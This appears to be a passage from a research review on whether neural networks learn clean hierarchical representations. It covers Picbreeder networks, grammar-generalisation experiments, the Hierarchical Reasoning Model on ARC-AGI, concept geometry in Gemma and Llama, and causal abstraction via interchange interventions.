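In the evolved skull network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different hidden units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the output layer.

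Changing single weights produced an equally sharp contrast. In the evolved skull, one weight controls how far the mouth opens and another makes the skull wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull, changing any weight just distorts the picture. People judged these changes by eye. The printed examples are a selection, but Kumar and colleagues published the full set.

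The trained network might still have clean features along directions that combine many units, as concept directions do. But when Kumar and colleagues re-expressed each layer using the directions along which its activations vary most, the patterns became only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, which does not depend on treating single units as special. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, and the trained one did not. This is good evidence that these particular trained networks are tangled.

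It is less clear why Picbreeder's networks have cleaner structure than networks trained by gradient descent to produce the same pictures. Kumar and colleagues emphasise the order of discovery. Symmetry appeared among the skull picture's ancestors between iterations 20 and 36, well before any of them looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. But Picbreeder also differed in having human choices and networks that started small and grew. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley helps to separate these factors. It used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Picbreeder, but with finished Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets and no human choices. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target, and not just gradient descent, contributes to the messier structure.

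This ideal also requires more than the compression that Ruthenis relies on. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest network for drawing a skull need not have a weight that opens the mouth, since the picture never shows the mouth moving. Information about what should vary has to come from elsewhere. In Picbreeder, much of it may have come from the people who picked the pictures, but a network trained on one finished picture has no access to it.

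### Larger networks and varied data

A natural objection is that these networks are tiny and each draws one picture, whereas a large model sees many variations on the same concepts. A network trained to draw a million skulls might do best by learning symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues accept that this could happen, but think more examples might also produce more tangled networks with a lower loss. They suggest training on two, four, eight or more skulls as future work.

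Kumar and colleagues' examples from large models do not settle whether those models have fractured representations. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but gave 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 gets both right. Kumar and colleagues say that GPT-4 may have unified its ways of adding, or may merely have better coverage. If failures count as evidence of fracture but successes do not count against it, tests of behaviour alone cannot refute the hypothesis. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the problem in causal terms, saying that two representations can match on all observations but differ under intervention.

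Simulations of gene networks give the reply some support. In these simulations, a single network can face several demands at once, much as one set of weights must fit varied data. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* argues that modules arise when a network must gain new patterns of activity while preserving old ones. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, adding a second required pattern raised the average modularity score from −0.16 to 2.46. The increase was greater in sparser networks, so varied demands and sparse connections seem to strengthen each other's effect on modularity.

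*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) tests the reply on transformers trained on sequences from artificial sources, which are made of several independent parts. A representation of every joint combination would vary in 242 dimensions, while a factored one, which tracks each part separately, would vary in 10. (Five parts with three states each would give 3⁵ − 1 = 242 and 5 × 2 = 10.) The paper concludes that transformers favour the factored form. This shows that ordinary training can represent independent parts separately, but such parts are not levels of a hierarchy, and the sources were much simpler than natural text.

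Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added an explicit pressure to gradient descent. They trained a second network, an autoencoder, to compress each internal pattern of the main one into just two or four numbers and then rebuild it. The main network then minimised

L = L_task + λ · L_rebuild,

where L_rebuild is the autoencoder's error and λ sets the strength of the pressure. Because they rescaled the patterns first, the main network could not reduce the error simply by making its activations smaller. The autoencoder learned mostly from patterns it already rebuilt well, which kept it from adapting to the irregular ones.

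In successful runs on the Picbreeder butterfly, hidden units became more regular and symmetric, although the results depended on the random starting weights and the networks drew the small body slightly less well. Sheppard and colleagues also trained transformers on half of the 9,312 division problems modulo 97. Such models typically memorise the training problems and only much later solve the others, a delay known as grokking. With an ordinary penalty on the weights, the median run took 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems. Adding the best version of the new pressure reduced this to 8,000. Without the weight penalty, the median was 1,255,000 steps without the new pressure and 11,000 with it, although two of the eight runs with the new pressure never reached 99%.

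These differences are large, but they are measured in training steps, which don't include the computation needed to run the second network. An autoencoder with fixed random weights also helped in some versions, reducing the 98,000 steps to 33,000 in one of them, so any narrow bottleneck may provide part of the benefit. All eight transformers with neither pressure eventually solved the unseen problems, so on this task the extra pressure led to general solutions much sooner but wasn't necessary for them.

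Sheppard and colleagues find evidence both for and against clean structure in large language models. Researchers have found orderly geometric structures for concepts such as the days of the week, but GPT-5's score at following instructions dropped by 18.3% when testers altered prompts without changing their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may have unified representations of well-covered topics and fractured ones of rare topics.

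### Building the levels in

Designers could also put the hierarchy into the architecture. The best-known recent attempt is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore laboratory Sapient published in June 2025. It has 27 million parameters and two modules, a slow "planner" and a fast "worker", that repeatedly update an internal state. An outer loop feeds each result back in to be refined until the model ends the loop. Sapient reported that HRM scored 41% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid.

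ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32%, and then replaced or varied its components. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that an ordinary transformer with the same number of parameters and the same training set-up came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM used more computation, which may account for some of that gap. The two were level when the outer loop ran only once.

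The outer loop made a much bigger difference. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher even when it used only one pass after training.

Other work also found that the two-level design contributed little. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), a version with eight layers in the fast module and no slow module performed about as well as the original, which had four layers in each. ARC Prize reports that the Tiny Recursive Model, a single network with about 7 million parameters, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. That score should be read with some caution because *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting over 1,000 samples added 10.75 points and that accuracy fell to zero without the correct identifier for each puzzle.

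*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) still found that HRM's slow and fast states were separable on Sudoku and mazes, and that researchers could intervene on each. *RoSeViT* (2026) also reports a small gain, 2.1 points on ARC-AGI-1, from separating the parts of an image model that hold context from those that serve as a workspace. But two modules that run at different speeds need not hold concepts at different levels of abstraction. HRM's designers included a module for planning, but the ablations suggest that the model could solve most of the same puzzles without it.

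### Testing whether varied data are enough

Varied data favour a shared mechanism only if separate ones have some disadvantage. A network with enough spare capacity could keep one routine for adding pencils and another for adding chickens. Sheppard and colleagues cite Morris and co-authors, who argue that language models memorise their training data until the data exceed the model's capacity, and only then begin to generalise. If they are right, variety favours a shared mechanism partly through limited capacity, much as a connection cost does.

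The skull experiment that Kumar and colleagues propose could separate the two explanations if researchers also varied the width of the network. They would train networks of several widths to draw one skull, ten skulls or thousands, all to the same accuracy and without a penalty on weights or connections. If variety in the data is enough, symmetric units and orderly responses to weight changes should appear as the number of skulls grows, and should remain in the widest networks. If a penalty is needed, the widest networks should go back to drawing the two sides of a skull separately until researchers add a penalty.

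Nobody can view a language model unit's response to every input, so language models need a different test. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) measures entanglement by disabling the part of a model that encodes a fact for one task and recording how performance changes on that task and on others. It first rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0. On questions with four options, a fall in accuracy from 85% to 40% becomes a fall from 0.8 to 0.2, a 75% loss.

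The same approach could test addition. If a model uses one mechanism for all addition, disabling the part that adds pencils should impair adding chickens equally and leave unrelated abilities intact. Researchers could repeat the test on topics with a lot of training text and topics with little. Finding separate mechanisms in well-covered topics would count against the claim that varied data is enough to produce clean structure. If separate mechanisms appeared only in rare topics, they would support the need for a pressure beyond fitting the data only where varied data is scarce.

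## Do networks learn the hierarchical rule when a shortcut also fits?

Grammar allows a cleaner test of whether fitting the data is enough, because experimenters can write training sentences that fit two rules equally well, one based on sentence structure and the other only on word order. They then test the trained network on new sentences where the rules disagree to see which rule it learned, if either.

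The standard case is the English yes-or-no question. A speaker turns "My walrus does move" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "does" to the front. "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" has two auxiliaries, and two rules pick the right one:

- The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.
- The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

The rules disagree when the extra clause belongs to the subject. From "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical rule produces "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule produces "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" The training data contain no questions of this kind, so a network with either rule scores 100% on familiar sentence types. On the new type, a network with the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one with the linear rule scores 0%.

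The example comes from a debate about how children learn language. Chomsky argued that children must have an innate bias towards the hierarchical rule, because they all learn it despite rarely hearing the sentences that would distinguish it from the other rule.

In a second task, the network changes past-tense sentences into the present tense. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should agree with its subject, "zebra", and become "swims", but a linear rule that uses the nearest noun, "yaks", gives "swim". A network with a general bias toward hierarchical rules should show it on both tasks.

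### Recurrent networks and built-in trees

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, tested recurrent networks in which one part reads the input sentence and another writes the output. They combined three types of recurrent unit with three types of attention and trained each combination from 100 random starting points. Eight of the nine combinations learned the training task. On the new questions, only two of the eight chose the main-clause auxiliary more often than not, with median scores of 0.78 and 0.64. On the tense task, none scored above 0.04, so neither success reflected a general preference for hierarchy. Scores also varied widely between runs of the same design, in one case from 0.17 to 0.90.

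One model did prefer the hierarchical rule on both tasks, with scores of 0.99 and 0.94. It received each sentence's correct parse tree, which shows how words group into phrases, and combined the words in the order the tree gave. The same model scored 0.05 and 0.07 with trees that always branched to the right. An ordinary recurrent network whose input had brackets around the correct phrases scored 0.35 and 0.00. The preference therefore needed both the correct tree and an architecture that combined words in the tree's order.

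McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require syntactic structure in the architecture. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) then reported that transformers also have a strong bias toward linear rules, and attributed their success on grammar benchmarks mainly to large training sets.

### Longer training

Two years later, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) argued in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. Researchers commonly end training when accuracy on familiar sentence types stops improving. At that point, mean accuracy on the new types was below 40% for questions and below 50% for tense. When they continued training to 300,000 steps, it reached about 80%, and several runs were nearly perfect. They called the delay structural grokking, after a similar delay on arithmetic problems.

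The number of layers also mattered. In 10 runs at each depth from 2 to 10 layers, most runs succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep models rarely did. The size of the weights did not predict which depth would work. A better predictor was a score for how closely a tree-shaped computation could approximate what the transformer did with a sentence, and this score was highest at the most successful depth.

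However, the trees that best approximated the failed models also grew closer to the correct parse during training. So a network can process sentences in a roughly tree-like way and still form questions by the linear rule.

### What the network has to predict

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, noticed that the earlier networks had learned to produce an output sentence from an input sentence, whereas Murty and colleagues had trained language models, which predict every word of both sentences. Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five tasks, including German questions and passive sentences, with five runs for each setting. Nearly all the models learned the familiar sentence types, but only language modelling gave consistently high scores on the new ones. It averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense.

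The closest alternative to language modelling used the same kind of transformer but counted errors only on the output sentence. On English questions, its best average was 60%, with 12 layers, compared with 76% for language modelling. On German questions and passives, it did about as well as language modelling in some settings, so predicting the input sentence helps but is not always necessary.

The training objective also affected what recurrent networks learned. Ahuja and colleagues found that a recurrent network trained as a language model learned the hierarchical rule for questions, while the same type of network trained only to produce outputs did not. This weakens the case that tree structure must be built into the architecture, at least for the question task.

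### Two rules in the same network

A gradual rise in the score might mean that the hierarchical rule slowly replaces the linear one. To check, Ahuja and colleagues looked for smaller networks inside the trained ones by switching off attention heads without changing any other weights. They kept one set of heads chosen to fit 100 examples of the new questions, and another chosen to fit the training data while getting those examples wrong.

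After 15,000 steps, the full model scored 30% on the new questions. A subnetwork that used only some of its heads and followed the hierarchical rule scored 100%. Another, which followed the linear rule, scored 0% but was still perfect on familiar types. The search could find the linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full model scored only 5%. Both remained at the end of training. The same search found neither in networks with random weights, so the selection procedure alone does not explain the result.

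When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a linear subnetwork. A model trained on ambiguous data may therefore score high and still contain a working shortcut that has lost most of its influence on the output. In models with a single attention head per layer, the search found neither a linear nor a hierarchical subnetwork, even though these models scored about 70% on average. Ahuja and colleagues leave open what those models had learned.

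### An explanation from simplicity

The linear rule looks simpler, so it is surprising that language models often end up with the hierarchical one. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the hierarchical rule belongs to a simpler description of the whole sentence. They compare grammars G for the training data D by Bayes' rule,

p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G),

where p(D | G) measures how well the grammar fits and p(G) is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules. They used a simplified agreement task, for which they could write out the competing grammars by hand, and two training sets, one with 120 sentence types and one with 12. The logarithms of the probabilities are below, with higher (less negative) numbers being better.

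| Grammar | Simplicity, 120 types | Fit, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| List of memorised sentence types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any kind of word may follow any other | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

For 120 types, the linear grammar fits slightly better, but the hierarchical grammar has the better total because it needs only 38 rules, compared with 63. For 12 types, the grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other has the best total. Transformers trained on the larger set produced the hierarchically correct main verb nearly 100% of the time. Those trained on the smaller set did so about 50% of the time, which shows no preference for either rule.

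This agreement between theory and experiment is suggestive, but it rests on two training sets that differ in several ways. The larger set has more varied sentences, and only it contains relative clauses, such as "who doesn't sing", some of them inside the subject. Either difference could explain the result without the simplicity of grammars playing a role. Ahuja and colleagues describe the evidence as a correlation and do not claim that the transformers contain these grammars.

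### The mix of training sentences

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) varied the training sentences and trained language models from 50 random seeds per condition, where each seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. They concentrated on centre embedding, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move". The training questions cannot include centre embedding, because it would reveal the hierarchical rule. But half of the usual training set consists of statements that the model only has to repeat, and these statements can include it.

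All the models learned the training task perfectly. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule for questions, even when the data included other statements to copy. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. On the tense task, most runs failed to learn the hierarchical rule when 5% of the sentences had centre embedding, but most learned it when 50% did.

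Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome much less predictable. Even when only 10% of the statements lacked centre embedding, the runs that stabilised ended near either 100% or 0% on the new questions, depending on the seed. Other runs kept swinging between high and low scores. An average of 75% over five seeds, like the one in Ahuja and colleagues' experiment, could therefore come from five models, none of which scored close to 75%.

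The number of different sentence structures also mattered. Qin and colleagues held the number of statements at 50,000, all of them centre-embedded, and changed only how many distinct syntax trees they used:

- With fewer than 5 trees, training was stable, but the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen.
- With 5 to 20 trees, scores on new structures were unstable.
- With 50 or more, the models reliably learned the general hierarchical rule.

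When 99% of the statements lacked centre embedding, more variety among the remaining 1% led models to commit to the linear rule, so variety did not in itself favour the hierarchical rule.

These results suggest a different explanation for structural grokking, which Qin and colleagues attribute to competition between sentences that favour different rules. By their account, a model trained on only one kind of sentence learns the corresponding rule without a long transition. The experiments used small transformers and a vocabulary of 72 words, so the exact proportions probably do not carry over to large language models.

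### Grammars with no shortcut

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether transformers can learn a deep hierarchy at all when no simple linear rule fits. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small on strings from artificial grammars with seven levels. As in the Random Hierarchy Model, each symbol expands into symbols one level down, but the expansions have two or three symbols, so group boundaries shift from string to string. The hardest grammar uses only three symbols at each level below the top, which makes short stretches of text highly ambiguous. Its strings are typically about 250 symbols long.

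The models saw only the strings. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to recover, for each position, the hidden symbols above it in the parse tree. For the hardest grammar, a transformer with a modern method of encoding position gave these results:

| Level of the hidden symbol | Trained model | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Just above the text | 100% | 71.3% |
| Two above | 97.7% | 49.9% |
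| Three above | 95.2% | 44.6% |
| Four above | 93.3% | 59.1% |
| Just below the root | 94.2% | 68.6% |

Information about a phrase was concentrated near its last symbol, the first point where a left-to-right model has processed the whole phrase.

The attention patterns resembled dynamic programming, the textbook method for parsing such strings. It solves small problems, stores the answers and combines them. Suppose a grammar has the rule a → b c. If the symbols from position k to i can form a b, and those from i to j can form a c, then those from k to j can form an a. A model that stores information about each phrase at the phrase's end would have to attend from j back to i to combine the two. Allen-Zhu and Li subtracted the average attention for each distance and found that the ends of phrases attended most strongly to the ends of adjacent phrases.

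But Allen-Zhu and Li also trained a model in which every head had to average over a fixed number of previous positions, regardless of the text. This model could not selectively attend to phrase ends, yet probes recovered its hidden symbols about as accurately (93.5% just below the root). It completed strings less well than the best models. Attention to phrase ends may help with generation, but a transformer can represent the parse tree without it. They ran each training experiment only once, so they could not have seen differences between seeds like those in the question task.

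Other studies examine how the levels are learned. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) controlled how far correlations extended along a string. Their transformers came close to the exact method for inferring the hidden symbols. During training, they learned correlations over increasingly long distances, one level of the tree after another. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) adapts the Random Hierarchy Model to rules of mixed length, bringing the theory closer to Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars.

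### Subgoals in models of behaviour

The same question arises for hierarchies of subgoals and actions. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models to predict the next action of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some agents moved on a simple grid, and others controlled the joints of a simulated four-legged robot. The data contained observations and actions but no labels for the subgoals.

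In the grid world, a linear probe could read the current subgoal from the activations. The probe became more accurate as the agent's actions revealed more about where it was heading. Accuracy also rose from the early layers to the middle ones, then stayed high.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether they could use this information to control the agent's behaviour. For each subgoal, they trained a matrix U that changes a layer's activation e to e + Ue, keeping the original model fixed. When they switched these matrices on in the right order, the agent solved tasks that were longer than any in training and had their subgoals in new orders. The method worked best in the middle of the network. In the later layers, they could still read the subgoal with the probe, but changing the activation had less effect on the agent's behaviour.

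These matrices required subgoal labels, so Kobayashi and colleagues next trained a second network to discover the subgoals itself. At each moment t, it proposes a new code z̃ and mixes it with the previous one,

z_t = β_t z̃_t + (1 − β_t) z_{t−1},

where β_t is between 0 and 1. A value near 0 keeps the current behaviour going, and a value near 1 switches to a new one. Nothing in the training objective directly rewarded rare switching, but β stayed near 0 most of the time and jumped almost exactly when the agent changed subgoals. The second network did have two advantages. During training it could see the whole sequence, including the future, and a penalty limited how much information it could pass on.

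In a control experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together instead of freezing the first, and the second usually switched only once, at the beginning. This is good evidence that learning to predict actions had already organised the first network around subgoals.

When the first network chose actions one at a time, it recombined those subgoals to complete a new task only about once in a million attempts, too rarely for ordinary reinforcement learning to improve it. Reinforcement learning that chose among the discovered codes, however, reached a high success rate. A model can therefore represent the parts of a plan without being able to put them together in a new order. Kobayashi and colleagues caution that they built the tasks from subgoals. The agents' next actions depended on those subgoals, so the experiments do not show whether a model would prefer subgoals to an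 equally good flat strategy.

### Separating the explanations

In the grammar experiments, language models learn the hierarchical rule most reliably when they train for a long time on many different sentence structures, some with centre embedding. Centre embedding alone is not enough. McCoy and colleagues' training set included centre-embedded statements, but most of their recurrent networks still learned the linear rule for questions.

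Researchers disagree about which condition leads networks to learn the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues emphasise the training objective, and Qin and colleagues the data. The two may be connected. A network that only has to copy a statement can reproduce its auxiliary from the input, but a language model must also predict that auxiliary when it first appears. To choose between "do" and "does" after an embedded clause, it has to keep track of the subject. Language modelling may therefore help because it trains the network to find the main clause's subject in centre-embedded statements. The explanation based on simplicity is broader because it involves the structure of the whole sentence.

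One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would train language models on the usual questions and centre-embedded statements but exclude each statement's main auxiliary from the loss, both where it first appears and in the copy. The models would still read every sentence and predict all the other words. If the hierarchical rule depends on practice at agreement, it should largely disappear. If it comes from a bias toward the simpler grammar of the whole sentence, the exclusion should make little difference. For a control group of models, researchers would exclude a different word in each statement from the loss.

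The design would need at least 50 syntax trees, so that memorisation does not decide the result, and about 50 seeds per condition. It would also need to report every run's score, not only the average. Repeating it at several depths would also help resolve a smaller disagreement about how depth affects performance. Murty and colleagues' language models did worse when they were very deep, but the models that Ahuja and colleagues trained only on output sentences did best on English questions when they had 12 layers.

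## Do large models store and use concepts at several levels?

Kobayashi and colleagues could read subgoals from layers where editing them had less effect on the agent's behaviour. The same gap between containing information and using it matters for large language models, because people who say that these models have concepts at several levels may mean any of three things:

- A level can be decoded. From the activation for "Osaka", a probe can recover "Japan" and "Asia".
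- A level has a regular geometry. The directions for "Japan" and "Asia" stand in a relation that mirrors the relation between the two places.
- The model computes with a level. It gets from "Osaka" to some answer by way of "Japan", so replacing "Japan" with another country changes the answer.

Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. For instance, Allen-Zhu and Li's probes decoded many hidden symbols even from untrained networks.

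### A child's offset from its parent

The best-known geometric result concerns the last step of a language model. The model has computed a final activation ℓ, it has an output vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary, and the probability of each token is

P(y) ∝ exp(ℓ · g(y)).

Adding a vector v to ℓ raises the score of token y by v · g(y). Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, asked what v must look like if it is to mean "animal" and nothing else. It should make animal words more likely as a group without favouring some of them over others. If it raised "dog" more than "robin", it would partly mean "mammal". They prove that such a vector has the same product with every animal word and, for a suitable choice of origin, a product of zero with every other word. From this they derive a rule for any narrower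 concept, such as "bird":

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0.

The vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus an offset, and the offset is perpendicular to "animal".

For a three-dimensional example, let the output vectors be (2, 1, −4) for "robin", (2, −4, 1) for "dog" and (0, 0, 0) for "table". The concept vectors below change the three scores as follows.

| Vector added | "robin" | "dog" | "table" |
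|---|---|---|---|
| Animal (2, 0, 0) | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Bird (2, 1, 0) | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mammal (2, 0, 1) | 0 | +5 | 0 |

The offset from "animal" to "bird" is (0, 1, 0), and its dot product with the animal vector, (2, 0, 0), is zero. Adding the animal vector multiplies the odds of "robin" against "table" by e⁴, or about 55, but doesn't change the odds of "robin" against "dog". The vectors for "bird" and "mammal" have a cosine similarity of 0.8 because they share the animal component.

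The theorem says what follows if such vectors exist, and in a trained model they can exist only approximately. It also requires a particular way of measuring angles. If γ(y) is the output vector the model really uses, Park and colleagues work with

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) · (γ(y) − mean of γ),

a transformation called whitening, which gives the cloud of output vectors the same spread in every direction. With ordinary angles, the offsets in the model they tested were not perpendicular.

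Park and colleagues studied Gemma-2B using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. They estimated a vector for each noun category from 70% of its words. For most categories, the inner product of this vector with the output vectors of the remaining words was close to the predicted value, while for random words it was near zero. When they shuffled the output vectors among the words, it was near zero for the held-out words too. Most of these noun categories can therefore be decoded from the output vectors.

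Park and colleagues also added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the final activation. The log odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by an average of only −0.06. The standard deviation of the second change was 1.2, so the odds for a single pair of words often changed by a factor of about three, in either direction. More importantly, the change in log odds depends only on the output vectors and is the same for every text. The test therefore describes the model's output vocabulary, and they say they do not address what happens inside the network.

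### Made-up categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, objects that this geometry turns up where it should not. The post reports running the original code on five nonsense categories, including one that begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". Their vectors looked perpendicular, just as the animals' vectors did, and so did vectors computed from an untrained model's output layer. Words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values there.

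One reason is that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random vectors in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.022 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

Another reason is specific to parents and children. Take six tokens, a to f, whose vectors are perpendicular and of length 1. Following the post, call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a, on its own, a "lant". A natural vector for a category is the average over its members, which gives (a + b + c)/3 for "blegg" and a for "lant". Then

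v_blegg · (v_lant − v_blegg) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

The offset is perpendicular to the parent even though the categories mean nothing. The child's members only need to be members of the parent too. Whitening brings the output vectors of real models closer to being perpendicular to one another. It could make them exactly perpendicular if a model had no more tokens than dimensions, but Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, far more than its dimensions, so the effect is only approximate.

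Park and colleagues give a similar derivation in an appendix and also ran controls. In one, replacing each concept's parent with a random category moved the cosine far from zero. This control is weaker than it looks, because subtracting any unrelated vector of the same length gives a cosine of about −0.71.

In their other, better control, they estimated each category's vector from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. The cosine between parent and offset then fell to about −0.2 with shuffled output vectors but stayed near zero with the real ones. A real category's vector evidently depends little on which of its words are used, so the members do share something. The similarity between siblings also suggests this. "Bird" and "mammal" have similar vectors in the real model, but siblings become nearly perpendicular after shuffling, whereas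 parents and children still have similar vectors.

These controls counter the objection that the categories themselves are an artefact. But perpendicular offsets still aren't evidence of hierarchy, because made-up categories have them too. The similarity between siblings is more informative.

Perpendicular contrasts also follow from Nava and Wyart's explanation of the geometry by word co-occurrence. In their idealised model, the product of two words' vectors depends only on how many steps separate the words in the tree, through some function f. "Animal" is one step from "bird" and one from "fish", and "plant" is three steps from each. So

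(animal − plant) · (bird − fish) = f(1) − f(1) − f(3) + f(3) = 0,

whatever f is. A contrast between two broad categories is perpendicular to a contrast within one of them, simply because the distances are symmetric. A model with this geometry might therefore never use "animal" as a step in working anything out.

### Concepts in the middle layers

Park and colleagues' method applies only to the final layer and to words that are single tokens. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked inside the network and at longer names, such as "Babe Ruth". They call their method Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE). It works like this:

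1. Give the model a prompt such as "Osaka is part of". Record the activation at the last token of "Osaka" in one layer, and the average activation for "Japan" in a chosen layer.
2. Approximate the model's computation from one to the other by a linear map, R(s) = Ws + b. The matrix W is the slope of the parent's representation with respect to the child's, averaged over examples. Every domain and every step of the hierarchy, such as city to country or country to region, has its own map.
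3. Run the map backwards from the parent, using an approximate inverse of low rank, W†(o − b), where o is the parent's representation. After averaging and rescaling, this gives a direction for "part of Japan" among the representations of places.

To decode a parent, they pick the one whose direction has the largest product with the child's activation. To steer, they edit the child's activation h in every layer,

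h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old),

where v_old is the direction for the true parent, v_new the one for another parent, and β the strength. They count a success if the model then gives the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

The five domains were locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. Sakata and colleagues kept only the facts that a model already got right in a multiple-choice test, and they tested on branches that the maps had not seen. For locations, they trained on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, next to those of a standard linear classifier, were:

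| | Locations | Topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding, LHE | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Decoding, classifier | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Steering, LHE | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Steering, classifier | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The classifier was trained on part of the test data because it cannot predict a parent that is missing from its training data. Despite this advantage, it did worse than LHE throughout. One edit made the model place Silvassa, an Indian city, in Japan, but another failed to make it identify LeBron James as a tennis player.

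Some of the other models scored high on decoding but low on steering. Sakata and colleagues compared Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on examples that all four knew. For organisms, Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, scored 0.90 on decoding and 0.65 on steering, while Qwen3 14B, the largest, scored 0.80 and 0.12. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the representations influencing Qwen3 14B's predictions may not be linear.

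The low-rank inverse worked best with about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. These dimensions differ between domains. A map trained on one domain could often decode another, but steering the second domain with the map's directions worked much less well, and almost never worked for some pairs. The domains do seem to share a shape. In plots, the directions form clusters, one for each branch, with depth varying inside each cluster. To compare such shapes without matching individual concepts, Sakata and colleagues used a topological distance, which is smaller when two clouds of points are more similar. It averaged 1.88 between two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a baseline, such as nouns from film reviews.

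That gap probably overstates the similarity. The points for the hierarchical domains had passed backwards through the learned maps, while those for the nouns came straight from the model, so some of the gap may come from this difference in processing.

The steering results also have a simpler explanation. The maps are derived from how the model computes the parent's name, so an edit could just make the word "Japan" more likely without changing the model's representation of where the city is. Because LHE decodes each step separately, its answers can conflict. It assigned Leping, a Chinese city, to both India and Eastern Asia. This may be an error in the method, but a model that derived the region from the country could not place Leping in both. These experiments support the claim that several levels are linearly available in the middle layers, but they do not show that the model derives one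 level from another.

### Swapping an intermediate value

Causal abstraction tests claims about the intermediate steps in a network's computation. A researcher writes a high-level model, a small algorithm with named intermediate variables, and maps each variable to the part of the network thought to hold it. The algorithm is a faithful summary of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

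Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c, with S = a + b as a variable in between. The test, called an interchange intervention, needs two inputs. Let the base input be (1, 2, 3), for which S = 3 and the answer is 6. Let the source input be (4, 5, 7), for which S = 9. In the algorithm, replacing the base value of S with the source value gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher runs the source input, copies the part of the activation that supposedly holds S, pastes it into the run on the base input and reads the output. The output depends on what that part really holds:

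| Content of the copied part | Output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 12 |
| b + c | 13 |
| a alone | 9 |
| The whole sum | 16 |
| Nothing that the output depends on | 6 |

Repeating this for many pairs of inputs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

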